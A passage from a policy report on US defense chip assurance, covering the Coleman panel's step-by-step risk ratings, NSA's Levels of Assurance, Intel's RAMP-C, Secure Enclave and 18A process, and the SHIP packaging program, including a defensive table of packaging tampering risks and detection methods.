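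Estimates of the cost of a classified overlay ran from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel said that none was credible without supporting analysis. The wide range suggests that the estimators had different things in mind, since a separate production line would cost much more than locked cabinets and cleared supervisors. The panel considered classified work a matter of handling data and said it didn't need its own line.

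The panel's most controversial finding was its rating of the risk at each step of making and using a custom chip, given the protections available in 2023. A rating of "Varies" means that the risk depends on decisions by the program office.

| Step | Likelihood of tampering | Risk to integrity | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Design | High | High | Varies |
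| Verification | Medium | Medium-high | Varies |
| Mask-making | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium-high |
| Testing finished chips | High | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration | High | High | Varies |
| System integration and testing | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Operation and maintenance | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The panel said that past efforts had concentrated on masks and wafers and done little for the most vulnerable steps. If it is right, the government has spent two decades protecting one of the safest parts of the process. The department also has the most influence over design, where the risk is greatest, because its own contractors do that work, and the least over the foundries, where the risk is small. The panel therefore wanted new money to go to design, packaging, testing and configuration.

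### Is wafer fabrication really the safest step?

Chips are probably easier to attack during design, when the code is still readable, than during manufacturing. By the time a layout reaches the factory, it consists of billions of shapes, and a saboteur has to find the right ones, change them without breaking something else, and get the change past mask inspection and process control. Coleman's panel thought it would be "extremely difficult" to do this undetected. It added that foundries protect their customers' designs so closely that attackers would find almost any other target easier.

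The panel rated the consequences of tampering as high at every step, so its ranking depends entirely on how likely an attack is. The panel relied on its members' judgment for that likelihood because it had no results from RAMP's fabrication data. Some members worked for companies with a stake in the answer, including Intel, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Raytheon. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor on the panel, also gave it the briefing on how TSMC manages assurance. These people know far more about factories than most critics do, and members from NSA and Sandia agreed with them, but the panel was not neutral.

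Research on Trojans gives reasons to doubt this approach. Process control is meant to detect departures from the factory's normal results, often by measuring small test structures at a few places on the wafer, but a Trojan made with an altered mask can consist of normal transistors and wires. Mask inspection should find the extra shapes unless the saboteur has also changed the file that the inspectors use for comparison. Even with the correct files and pictures of every cell, the Bochum team at first missed some substitutions at 28 nm.

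NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. That agrees with the panel about design but fits less well with its view of fabrication. The table rates each step separately, so it misses collusion, the paper's subject. An engineer at the design company could tell an accomplice at the factory exactly which gate to change, and each would need to do much less than if they worked alone.

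A more basic difficulty is that the foundry supplies the data. The panel acknowledged that the method depends on foundries being willing to share it. The method also depends on foundries being honest and on nobody having taken over the computers that keep their records. An honest foundry will report the traces a lone saboteur leaves, but a foundry under pressure from a government could report whatever the customer expects to see.

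Design and testing are easier targets than the wafer for most attackers, so it makes sense to spend money on protecting them first. The claim that an attack on a wafer would be noticed seems less sound. A top-tier state has the resources to attack the wafer, and it has more reason to do so once the easier targets are well protected.

The panel instead borrowed a British safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until further ones would cost far more than their benefit justifies. It knew of no defense program that had made chips by putting risk reduction first regardless of cost.

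### Three levels of assurance

The department sorts custom and programmable chips into three Levels of Assurance according to the harm that a failed or subverted system would do. The National Security Agency set out the scheme in 2022:

- At LoA1, failure would meaningfully reduce a US government capability, but the military could still carry out its essential operations.
- At LoA2, the consequences would be grave and essential operations might suffer, but backups could take over and the failure wouldn't spread across many systems.
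- At LoA3, failure would interrupt essential operations and could spread through many systems at once or threaten the government's existence.

The senior official who approves the program's major milestones sets the level for the whole system. The program then assesses each component. In an LoA3 aircraft, a component stays at LoA3 if its failure would end the mission or seriously degrade it. It drops to LoA2 if its failure would cause an acceptable loss of performance, and to LoA1 if the effect would be negligible.

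A component can be more important than it looks. The agency gives the example of a simple part that distributes power, which could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. It also says that a networked component should have at least as high a level as any other component to which it has an unfiltered connection. An accelerator's memory passes data straight to the compute dies, so the two would need the same level under this rule. Much of the equipment in a data center could need the same level for the same reason.

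Each level also defines which attacks the chip has to withstand. The agency rates an attack by what the attacker needs (access, technology and investment) and what the attacker gains (value of effect and targetability). The levels are cumulative, so LoA3 includes everything required at LoA1 and LoA2.

| Factor | LoA1 | LoA2 adds | LoA3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy point of entry | One difficult point, such as a cleared American or a computer network with no outside connection, or several easy ones | Several difficult points, such as people with different jobs in the factory |
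| Technology | Existing public tools and research | Methods not yet available but unlikely to fail | Anything a known adversary could feasibly develop |
| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to about 50 person-years | A national program that draws on many organizations |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Makes the system perform worse |
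| Targetability | Attacker controls the target and timing | Works on some systems, but the attacker can't choose which | Attacker has little control over the result |

LoA1 covers the most likely attacks, which are cheap and useful to the attacker. For example, a spy might break into a contractor's internet-connected network and add a few lines to the radar chip's code, with a trigger the spy controls. The radar program has to worry about someone at the factory making transistors that wear out early only at LoA3, the highest level. Nobody can choose when those transistors will fail, and an attacker gets little from a failure that may come at the wrong moment, so only the most critical systems need to pay for protection against this kind of sabotage.

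Under these definitions, the agency counts one cleared American as a difficult point of access, so an LoA2 chip has to withstand a single corrupt insider even if everyone who handles it has a clearance. The agency says in a footnote that the government has no specific way to assess whether a person is likely to take part in sabotage. It regards redundancy as an equally valid protection, presumably meaning that a second person or team does or checks the same work.

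The definitions also lend some support to both sides of the dispute over wafer fabrication. Several people in different factory jobs count as multiple difficult points of access, which puts a coordinated attack from inside the factory at LoA3. This fits the panel's view that such an attack is unlikely. But a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain counts as an easy point of access, as do foreign nationals from a high-threat country who can reach the chips. By that standard, buying wafers from TSMC gives an attacker an easy point of access, regardless of how well TSMC guards its factories.

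For each LoA1 threat, the agency lists approved protections that a program can choose from. LoA3 usually needs a separate threat analysis for each system, often with help from a Joint Federated Assurance Center laboratory. By this measure, a frontier developer defending model weights against a top-priority operation by a leading state would face LoA3 attackers, whatever level the Pentagon might assign to the chips.

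### NSA's 2026 guidance for custom chips

NSA first turned the five factors into practical instructions for custom chips on August 25, 2026, when it released a threat catalog and a guide to LoA1 for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). The catalog pairs 18 categories of attack with protections. According to Rambus, the threats span design requirements, software tools, purchased blocks, tape-out, fabrication, testing, packaging, delivery and user documentation. Jamison (2026) reports in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that the guides will rate these threats by the access, technology and resources they require, their likely effect, and how reliably an attacker could direct them.

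According to Rambus, the LoA1 guide keeps the rule on Trusted suppliers. If Trusted suppliers carry out the entire project, the program can rely on their procedures, though it may decide it needs more. If any step takes place elsewhere, NSA recommends extra checks on that step. Coleman's panel wanted a similar combination, with data and technical checks filling the gaps between accredited companies.

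Much of the guide concerns the design environment, including who may change a file, how engineers accept purchased blocks and software tools, how they plan tests, and what a design must satisfy before it moves to the next stage. The program office must still understand its own threats and choose suitable protections from the options. This flexibility is welcome, but the panel had found in 2023 that the department lacked access to the necessary expertise, and a program that misjudges its threats can choose the wrong protections.

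The exclusions matter more for AI. The guide mostly sets aside multi-die packages and confidentiality, and it doesn't cover the firmware and software that run on the chip. All three gaps affect AI accelerators, whose firmware helps control access to model weights.

The guide is also only the first of a series. In 2022 the National Security Agency (NSA) listed nine guides as available or planned, one at each level for programmable chips, custom chips and off-the-shelf parts. NSA's public list of its reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes four of them. Programmable chips have guides at all three levels, the last published in June 2023. Off-the-shelf parts have none, and custom chips have only the LoA1 guide, which was published four years after NSA defined the levels.

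### What became of the review's recommendations

The department and NSA have since moved slowly toward some of what Coleman's panel recommended. The looser buying rules of 2024 and 2025 fit the panel's view that programs should be able to combine methods. But the review may not have influenced them, since the GPS program and others had been pressing for the same thing for years.

The panel also wanted a new name, Microelectronics Assurance for National and Economic Security, to end the dispute between supporters of the two methods. One of the armed services would host an executive agent, an office to connect programs with suitable suppliers, pool their orders and keep a central store of data. A standards board led by NSA, with members from industry and universities, would write common rules in two parts, one for making chips and one for using them.

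It is unclear whether the department ever created either body. NSA's list of guidance doesn't use the new name and credits the Joint Federated Assurance Center with the levels and the reports. There was still no common standard in January 2026, when people from industry, universities and government met for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists shared terminology, tiered levels of assurance, and guidance for chiplets and AI hardware among their priorities.

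Accelerator buyers would care most about two of the neglected areas, off-the-shelf parts and packaging. The panel had criticized the department for leaving off-the-shelf parts out of quantifiable assurance even though it buys more of them than anything else. It had also asked for more investment in packaging, which it rated among the riskiest steps. Three years later, NSA's guidance still had gaps in both areas.

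Some of the panel's suggestions don't depend on the department. It urged designers to build checks into the chip, which it called design for assurance. Each chip could carry a permanent identity that the maker enters in a secure database as early as possible, so that a lookalike swapped in later could be detected. Small "canary" circuits could show whether the factory had followed the agreed process. Testers could probe "dark" circuitry, the parts of a chip that stay inactive in normal use and where a Trojan might be hidden. An accelerator designer could adopt all of these without waiting for a standard, though each takes some engineering time and a little chip area.

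### Who could get the data for an accelerator

In one respect, quantifiable assurance suits accelerators better than the other methods do, because it was meant for highly automated commercial factories and can cover every chip in an order of 100,000 without destroying any. TSMC cannot be accredited because of who owns it, but its chips can be checked this way as long as it agrees to share its records.

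Getting that agreement would be hard. A company that buys finished accelerators has no contract with the foundry and no right to the design files. It would have to ask Nvidia either to review the data on its behalf or to let outsiders see some of Nvidia's and TSMC's most valuable secrets. A developer that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, is in a better position because it already has much of the design data and orders enough chips to have some influence over its suppliers, which the Pentagon never had. It would still face the restrictions on purchased blocks that left the GPS chip's database incomplete.

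Most of an accelerator's dies are in its memory stacks, so the buyer would also have to persuade a memory maker to open its records. In the newest generation, a foundry sometimes makes the stacks' base dies, and the buyer would then have to persuade that foundry too.

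## Leading-edge fabrication at Intel: RAMP-C and the Secure Enclave

The government can check production data only if the foundry shares it, and TSMC has little reason to open its records to a customer as small as the Pentagon. So the government has also funded a leading-edge foundry in the United States. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, which left Intel as the only American company still developing and making leading-edge logic chips.

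The Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes - Commercial program (RAMP-C) helped Intel prepare a new process, Intel 18A, for outside customers. A second program, the Secure Enclave, pays Intel to make leading-edge chips for the government. RAMP-C was about access to a factory, while Microsoft's similarly named RAMP pilot was about checking design data.

The name 18A refers to 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometers, but no part of the chip is actually that size. The process introduced RibbonFET transistors and PowerVia power delivery together. In a RibbonFET transistor, the gate wraps all the way around thin ribbons of silicon, which gives it better control of the current. PowerVia moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Together, these changes let a chip do more work per watt, which matters in satellites and missiles.

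PowerVia probably also makes finished chips harder to inspect, because it puts power wires on the back of an 18A chip. The Bochum researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip to see its cells, and infrared microscopy also images chips through the back. A laboratory could strip off the wires, but infrared light can't pass through metal, so PowerVia hinders infrared microscopy, which is non-destructive, more than it hinders the Bochum method.

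### What RAMP-C paid for

Intel had spent decades tailoring its factories to its own processors, whose designers could ask a colleague how a transistor behaved. An outside company needs that knowledge in a form its design software can use:

- A process design kit contains models of how the transistors behave, along with the rules a layout must follow, such as how close together two wires may be. Early versions let customers try out a design, and version 1.0 is normally the one they use for production.
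- Libraries supply ready-made circuits, such as logic cells, memories and the interfaces that connect a chip to other chips. Each has to be redesigned for every new process, usually by specialist vendors.
- Test chips show whether the models and the libraries match what the factory really makes. If a memory runs slower than the model predicted, engineers correct the model or the process before anyone commits an expensive product to it.

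A new foundry struggles to attract customers without libraries for its process, which vendors are reluctant to write until the process has customers. TSMC doesn't have this problem because vendors already write libraries for its processes. RAMP-C used public money to overcome the problem at Intel. *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot* (James, 2026) reports that the program paid Nvidia and others to run test chips on Intel's 18A process.

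Paying to attract commercial customers to Intel makes sense for the Pentagon because its own orders can't fill a leading-edge factory. If Intel attracted enough other business, defense programs could use the same process without having to sustain it. Intel's Kapil Wadhera said that defense programs would get the process at the same time as commercial customers "for the first time in decades".

According to Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, RAMP-C also aimed to show that the military can use state-of-the-art technology securely without a closed factory. This aim is close to the thinking behind quantifiable assurance, but nobody seems to have published which security methods RAMP-C tried or how well they worked.

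### Three phases, few published results

The Pentagon's research and engineering office led the program, and the Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, managed it. Intel received the work through a consortium, the National Security Technology Accelerator, under an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many of the usual procurement rules.

The first phase began in the autumn of 2021. Intel (2024) wrote that during this phase it set out its technology and yield plans, started work on the libraries and design tools, and prepared customers for their first test chips. Its partners across the program included Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, and the design-software makers Cadence and Synopsys.

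In the second phase, Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined the program to design chips for 18A. The third phase, which the department awarded in April 2024, covered manufacturing test chips and product prototypes. Intel later added two smaller defense suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems. All four defense companies could also use Intel's advanced packaging.

On July 28, 2026, Intel (2026) announced that it had completed RAMP-C and that the program had produced "validated prototypes". Eric Makara, the Pentagon's program manager for microelectronics, said that the program had developed leading-edge technology and the means to design for it.

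That success is hard to judge from outside. Intel and the department have named customers but don't appear to have disclosed what the prototypes do, how many designs reached the factory, how they performed or what the program cost. In 2024, the department's head of microelectronics said RAMP-C was meant to demonstrate prototype production in 2025, but it is unclear whether it met that date. More is known about the RAMP pilot's faults because an independent panel reviewed it.

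There is better evidence that the 18A process works, since Intel now sells laptop and server processors made on it. Regardless of how much RAMP-C contributed, the Pentagon got a working American process far more advanced than 12 nm. Defense programs may not use it, though, because designing a chip at this level is expensive and most weapons don't need one.

Some may prefer to adapt a commercial design. In July 2026 Intel introduced Starfire, a processor for satellites. *Intel sends its most advanced 18A node into orbit* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as competing on domestic production. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) reports that Intel designed Starfire for the US government by combining the 18A processor from its Panther Lake laptop chip with graphics circuits made on the older Intel 3 process. This avoids most of the design cost, but it offers little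 confidentiality because anyone can buy a Panther Lake laptop and study its processor.

### What the Secure Enclave is thought to be

In September 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $3 billion for the Secure Enclave under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. The Department of Defense manages the program with the Department of Commerce. Albon reported that the money would go toward improving commercial factories to create an "end-to-end production capability" for military needs. RAMP-C's customers are supposed to move to the Secure Enclave when they want chips in large quantities.

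The public knows little else about the Secure Enclave. The word "enclave" suggests a separate area, which Intel could create in two ways. One is to build a closed line with dedicated machines and cleared staff. This would be easier to secure, but a single extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine costs around $200 million, and the line would stand idle most of the time if it made only defense chips. The NSA's factory at Fort Meade had the same problem.

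The cheaper approach is to process government wafers on the same machines as everyone else's and control the information about them. Albon's description and RAMP-C's aim of doing without a closed factory both suggest this approach. If Intel follows the practice of accredited suppliers, cleared staff would handle the layouts, masks and tests. The wafers would travel in sealed carriers under a lot number from which ordinary operators could learn nothing about the customer.

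This is in effect what Coleman's panel called an overlay. Three billion dollars is a lot to spend on physical security and background checks alone, so the award probably also pays for equipment or production capacity.

Such an arrangement would help most with confidentiality and guaranteed access. How well it protects integrity depends on details that the government hasn't disclosed. On shared machines, engineers and maintenance workers without clearances might still be able to change a recipe, and a compromised control computer could treat one lot differently from the rest. Monitoring production data and inspecting samples would help, but it isn't publicly known whether the Secure Enclave includes either. It also isn't publicly known which factories take part, how many wafers they make for the government, what those chips are for, or whether anyone has tried to break the system.

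Its place in the buying rules is unclear too. Unless DMEA has accredited 18A without announcing it, a program that wants a custom chip from Intel would need to argue that no accredited supplier can make it, and then get approval for the risk. The argument should be easy to make for a chip that needs 18A.

### The government becomes a shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the remaining money into a stake in the company. Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, giving it 9.9% of the company for about $8.9 billion. Of the $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from the Secure Enclave. Intel had already received another $2.2 billion in grants.

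The government therefore used money meant for secure production to buy Intel shares as well. Taxpayers gained an asset, and Intel said it would still meet its Secure Enclave obligations. But the government gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion or to share in profits from the projects it had funded, two of its ways of holding Intel to its plans.

The shares give the government little control over Intel. It gets no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its stake therefore gives a Pentagon reviewer no additional right to see the factory's logs. Any such right would have to come from the Secure Enclave contract, which isn't public.

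The agreement includes one protection against a repeat of IBM's departure. For five years, the government can buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%. This makes selling the factories less attractive, though perhaps not by much, because the business was losing around $2 billion a quarter in 2026. It also does not prevent Intel from keeping its factories but ceasing to develop new processes, as GlobalFoundries did.

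In July 2025, a month before the deal, Intel had similarly warned that it might not go ahead with 14A, the successor to 18A, without outside customers. The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down the Stairs* (2025) argued that Intel's own products couldn't support 14A alone. It also predicted that the government would start pressing companies such as Nvidia to use Intel's factories, but reported no such pressure at the time.

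### How well 18A works

Intel's account of 18A in 2026 is mostly positive. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), from July, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that yields, the share of dies that work, were ahead of expectations. Chief financial officer David Zinsner added that 18A output had grown by more than 50% in a quarter and was about 25% above target. Intel didn't give the figures behind these comparisons, so output may have beaten the target because the factory did well or because the target was modest. Intel had reason to set a modest target by then. According to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026), Zinsner had admitted in June that 18A was late partly because the company had tried to do too much at once.

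Outside reports supply some of the missing numbers but disagree with one another. The research firm BlueFin reported that Intel had fixed a problem in which yields varied greatly from wafer to wafer. Until then, whether a chip worked fully, partly or not at all depended somewhat on luck, according to PCWPlus' *Az Intel végre kijavította chipgyártásának egyik nagy hibáját*. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, gives output of up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites", presumably Arizona and Oregon. That could mean 15,000 or 30,000 in total, and Intel hasn't published a figure that would settle it. Intel has been adding capacity and opened a factory for 18A in Chandler, Arizona, in the third quarter of 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported.

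The yield figures are further apart. In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) repeated a report that 18A yield had reached 85%. It traced the figure through a technology website and two social media users to research by the investment bank KeyBanc. In November, Tan put the yield at 70%. Yields usually rise as a process matures, so the July figure was probably wrong or measured something else. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that Tan didn't say which measure of yield he meant.

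The measure matters enormously for AI accelerators because their dies are so large. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and any defect ruins the die it lands on. The yield is then

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A die eight times as large has eight times as many chances of catching a defect, so its yield is Y⁸. If Tan's 70% describes a die of 100 square millimeters, roughly the size of a laptop processor's main die, the same factory would get 0.7⁸, or about 6%, on an accelerator die of 800 square millimeters. The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes and for the 85% figure.

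| Die that the yield figure describes | 800 mm² die, if the figure is 70% | 800 mm² die, if the figure is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm² | 0.3% | 7% |
| 100 mm² | 6% | 27% |
| 200 mm² | 24% | 52% |

Real accelerators do better than this because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main processing blocks active. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any. Still, a 70% yield could be good for laptop chips but poor for accelerators.

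Intel's costs are falling. Zinsner said in July that the main version of Panther Lake cost about half as much to make as it did at the start of the year. But the foundry business lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it lost another $1.9 billion in the third.

The next process, 14A, seems to be going more smoothly. As of July, Intel planned to begin risk production, the small batches that prove a process before mass production, in the second half of 2027. It also committed to high-volume production in 2028, so the threat to cancel 14A appears to be over. Zinsner said that defects were falling at a rate Intel hadn't seen since its 22 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Intel is the only source for these claims,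 and it was confident about 18A at a similar stage. In October it released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which gives outsiders nearly final design rules.

### Who has ordered chips

On November 18, 2026, Tan said that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. The company's technology chief later explained that the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. Intel hasn't disclosed who the customer is, how much it ordered or when production will start.

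Tan's statement is odd because Intel had announced outside customers before. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and that Intel didn't explain how the new deal differs. Perhaps the new customer has committed to production and Socionext only to a design. If so, none of RAMP-C's commercial partners had signed a production contract in the five years before November, though the unnamed customer could be one of those partners.

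Intel's accounts also show that outside customers provided $293 million of the foundry's $5.8 billion in second-quarter revenue, or about 5%. Intel's own product divisions provided the rest. Blackwood (2026), in *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, reports third-quarter foundry revenue of $6.7 billion. Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of internal sales from its company-wide total, which leaves roughly $400 million from outside customers. Blackwood also notes that Intel named no new high-volume customer for 14A in its results.

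No frontier AI accelerator is publicly committed to either process. The July rumor, which included orders from Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, is unconfirmed and came with the doubtful 85% yield figure. Other unconfirmed reports have linked Apple to 18A-P for Mac processors. Tan told investors in July that Intel's business of designing custom chips for others would expand from networking to computing "and eventually accelerators", which doesn't suggest anything imminent. Intel is also preparing its own data-center GPU, the D-Series, but the company hasn't become a major supplier to frontier developers.

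Microsoft has come closest, saying on the day of Tan's announcement that it would use Intel's packaging for a chip of its own design, which might or might not be an AI accelerator. This deal is separate from the unnamed 18A-P order, according to 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, and another company could make the dies. Starfire runs AI models, but its top version performs up to 75 trillion operations a second, compared with about 4,500 trillion for a B200 at what is probably a comparable precision.

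A developer that wanted accelerators on 18A would also have to compete with Intel for wafers. Tan said in October that Intel's immediate priority was to make more Xeon server processors, because it couldn't meet demand. Intel is partly responsible for the shortage. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) recounts how the company canceled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. The Pentagon can use priority-rated orders to get its few wafers ahead of others, but an AI company would need a large share of the factory's output and ordinarily couldn't use such orders.

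### Depending on one company

The arrangement with Intel resembles the one with IBM, in which the government relied on a single American company with a large and unprofitable chip business. IBM expected to lose $750 million a year if it kept its factories. Intel's foundry lost more than $1.5 billion in each of the two quarters to September 2026.

Intel would find it much harder to leave, however. Its factories make the processors it sells, so closing them would mean having a competitor make its main products. The foundry's loss also depends partly on the prices it charges Intel's other divisions, and the company as a whole made an operating profit in the third quarter. Intel also has money to invest, having raised $23 billion by selling shares, which has presumably reduced the government's stake to below 9.9%. A sudden exit like IBM's therefore seems unlikely in the next few years. Intel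 might more plausibly fall behind again, or favor its own products when capacity is short.

The government has slightly more influence at Intel than it had at IBM. Its $3.2 billion for the Secure Enclave is less than a sixth of what Intel planned to spend on factories and equipment in 2026 alone. Much of Intel's future depends on commercial demand that the Pentagon can't control, and accidents can also upset its plans. *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026) lists an accident at Intel's plant in Israel among the reasons for the company's weaker fourth-quarter forecast.

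Concentration creates a security problem as well as a supply problem. RAMP-C encouraged many customers to share one set of libraries, so a Trojan in a popular memory or interface block could end up in a Boeing chip, a Northrop Grumman chip and a commercial one. This would give a foreign intelligence service a strong reason to spend years getting into Intel or one of its library vendors. Shared blocks get more scrutiny because more engineers use them, but those engineers mostly look for ordinary bugs.

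The government's shares in Intel also create a conflict of interest. If the Pentagon found a serious weakness in Intel's production, announcing it could lower the value of the government's multibillion-dollar investment and drive away the commercial customers the factory depends on. Officials would probably tell the affected defense programs, but an AI developer buying from the same factory could be less sure of hearing about it.

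## Assured packaging: the SHIP program

Even if Intel made an accelerator's compute dies on 18A, someone would still have to package them with memory from another company. Coleman's panel rated packaging among the steps where tampering was most likely, and NSA's guide to custom chips mostly omits multi-die packages. The Pentagon's main attempt to secure this step is the State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) program. It pays two American companies, Intel and the radio-chip maker Qorvo, to combine different kinds of dies in single packages for defense contractors.

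### How several dies become one package

An interposer lies under all the dies in a package and has vertical connections through it to the substrate, whereas a silicon bridge sits only where two dies meet. Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues (2023), in *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package*, describe how Intel builds a package with its version, the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB):

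1. A factory makes a wafer of bridges using only the wiring steps of chipmaking. In one design, each bridge has four metal layers, with lines 2 microns wide and 2 microns apart. That allows 250 wires per millimeter of die edge.
2. The factory thins the wafer to less than 75 microns and cuts it into separate bridges.
3. The substrate maker builds up most of the laminated board, forms cavities near the top and glues a bridge into each one. It then adds the last insulating and metal layers, and drills down to the bridges to connect them.
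4. The assembly plant presses the dies onto the substrate with heat, so that tiny solder bumps bond the two together. Epoxy fills the gaps.
5. Testers check the finished package.

Each step gives an attacker something to add, swap or read.

| Step | What an attacker could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and shipping dies | Swap in a lookalike, or keep some dies to take apart | Die identity checks, exact counts |
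| Making the bridge or interposer | Add transistors that copy or alter passing signals | Imaging before assembly |
| Building the substrate | Route an internal signal to an outside contact | X-rays, tests for unexpected connections |
| Bonding | Add a die, or leave joints that fail early | X-rays, repeated heating and cooling |
| Final testing | Read the test patterns, or leave a debugging port open | A second test somewhere else |

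Packaging plants, like chip factories, run their own checks mainly to find accidental defects. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) also points out that most contract packaging and testing plants are outside the United States.

*SAFE-SiP* lists hardware Trojans, fault injection and probing among the attacks possible through an interposer. Intel's bridge should be fairly easy to check for tampering, provided the inspector examines it before the substrate maker embeds it. A good light microscope can resolve lines 2 microns wide, and a transistor would not belong in a bridge designed to contain only wiring.

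### Two tracks, at Intel and Qorvo

The Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, made the first SHIP awards in 2019, after a selection that took less than 90 days, according to NSWC Crane (2019). Intel and Xilinx competed for the digital track. Qorvo, Keysight, GE Research and Northrop Grumman competed for the radio-frequency track, which covers circuits that send and receive radio signals. SHIP adopted ideas from DARPA's CHIPS program, which had promoted common interfaces so that designers could reuse chiplets.

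In October 2020, the Department of Defense chose Intel and Qorvo for the second phase and awarded them a combined $172.7 million. *RF semiconductor packaging contract awarded to Qorvo by U.S. DoD program* (Daigle, 2020) reports that Qorvo's contract was worth up to $75 million. If the total includes that maximum, about $98 million was left for Intel. The whole second phase cost less than 6% of what the government later promised Intel for the Secure Enclave.

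Intel's first product, MCP1, has three main dies. One is an FPGA made on Intel's 10 nm process. Another, which Intel developed with outside companies, converts radio signals to digital data and back at up to 64 billion samples per second. The third handles fast connections to the rest of the system, such as Ethernet. MCP1 can sample radio signals directly, without the bulky analog stages that usually come first, and Poonjolai and colleagues say it can reduce size, weight and power up to eightfold compared with separate parts. MCP2 uses a different FPGA and two of each of the other dies, according to Crum's *State of the Art (SOTA) Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) Program* (2022). Crum led the Pentagon's packaging work, and his plan also included an MCP3 and an MCP4.

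The dies connect through Intel's Advanced Interface Bus (AIB), a public standard that any chiplet designer can use. AIB specifies only how signals physically travel between dies, not which die may read which part of the memory. Much of the industry has since moved toward a newer standard, UCIe.

The radio-frequency track is based in Richardson, Texas, where Qorvo planned a design center, an assembly and test plant, and a group for newer technology, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 524 IMAPS Examines the Dept of Defense SHIP Program* (2022). The plant would use methods Qorvo already ran in high volume offshore, so this part of SHIP was largely meant to bring existing work to the United States. Qorvo said its Richardson site held Category 1A Trusted accreditation for packaging, testing and wafer fabrication. The digital track relies on quantifiable assurance instead.

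In April 2023, BAE Systems received Intel's MCP1 and Qorvo's first module, MCM-1. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said MCP1 had arrived six quarters ahead of schedule (BAE Systems, 2023).

Getting the packages into weapons was harder, and the Pentagon started two follow-on projects to do it. One gave contractors early access to MCP1 and MCP2 so they could test the parts in existing systems, according to *DoW Rapidly Transitioning Microelectronic Technology into Field through STAMP* (2022) by NSTXL, the consortium that also handled Intel's RAMP-C award. Under this project, Lockheed Martin (2024) chose MCP2 for an electronic defense system that detects and identifies threats to the Navy's MH-60R helicopter. It planned to spend 18 months, until about October 2025, integrating the part.

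The other project, STEAM PIPE, pays for new packages. NSTXL's *Strategic Transition of Microelectronics to Accelerate Modernization* (2022) asked for devices that would go into a particular military system and also be available to other contractors. Seven awards followed in March 2024 to BAE, Lockheed Martin, Marvell, Northrop Grumman, Xilinx and two parts of Raytheon.

### Commercial dies beside sensitive ones

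SHIP's strategy is to buy most of a package commercially and add small defense chiplets where necessary, which is close to the functional disaggregation that NDIA's working group recommended in 2017. For the radar chip, an accredited plant might make only the classified circuit, as a chiplet of a few square millimeters, and an American assembly plant would join it to a commercial processor and memory.

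This makes economic sense for the Pentagon because the chiplet can stay on an older, cheaper process and other programs can reuse the commercial dies. An upgrade might replace only one die. Crum also described a separate SHIP effort to develop a way to design packages for export-controlled and classified work.

MCP1 is only a partial test of the strategy, because Poonjolai and colleagues don't describe any of its dies as a secret defense design. Instead of making a special chiplet, customers can add their secrets at configuration, after the package leaves Intel, as the military GPS program did. This is much cheaper.

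The strategy is weaker for integrity. Hamilton, the Navy engineer who told Congress in 2015 that testing alone wouldn't solve the problem, was SHIP's technical lead in 2019, when he said the Navy had "extensive technical means to assure the integrity of the products" from SHIP. He may well have been right about the assembly, but a perfectly assembled package can still contain a bad die.

### An untrusted die in a trusted package

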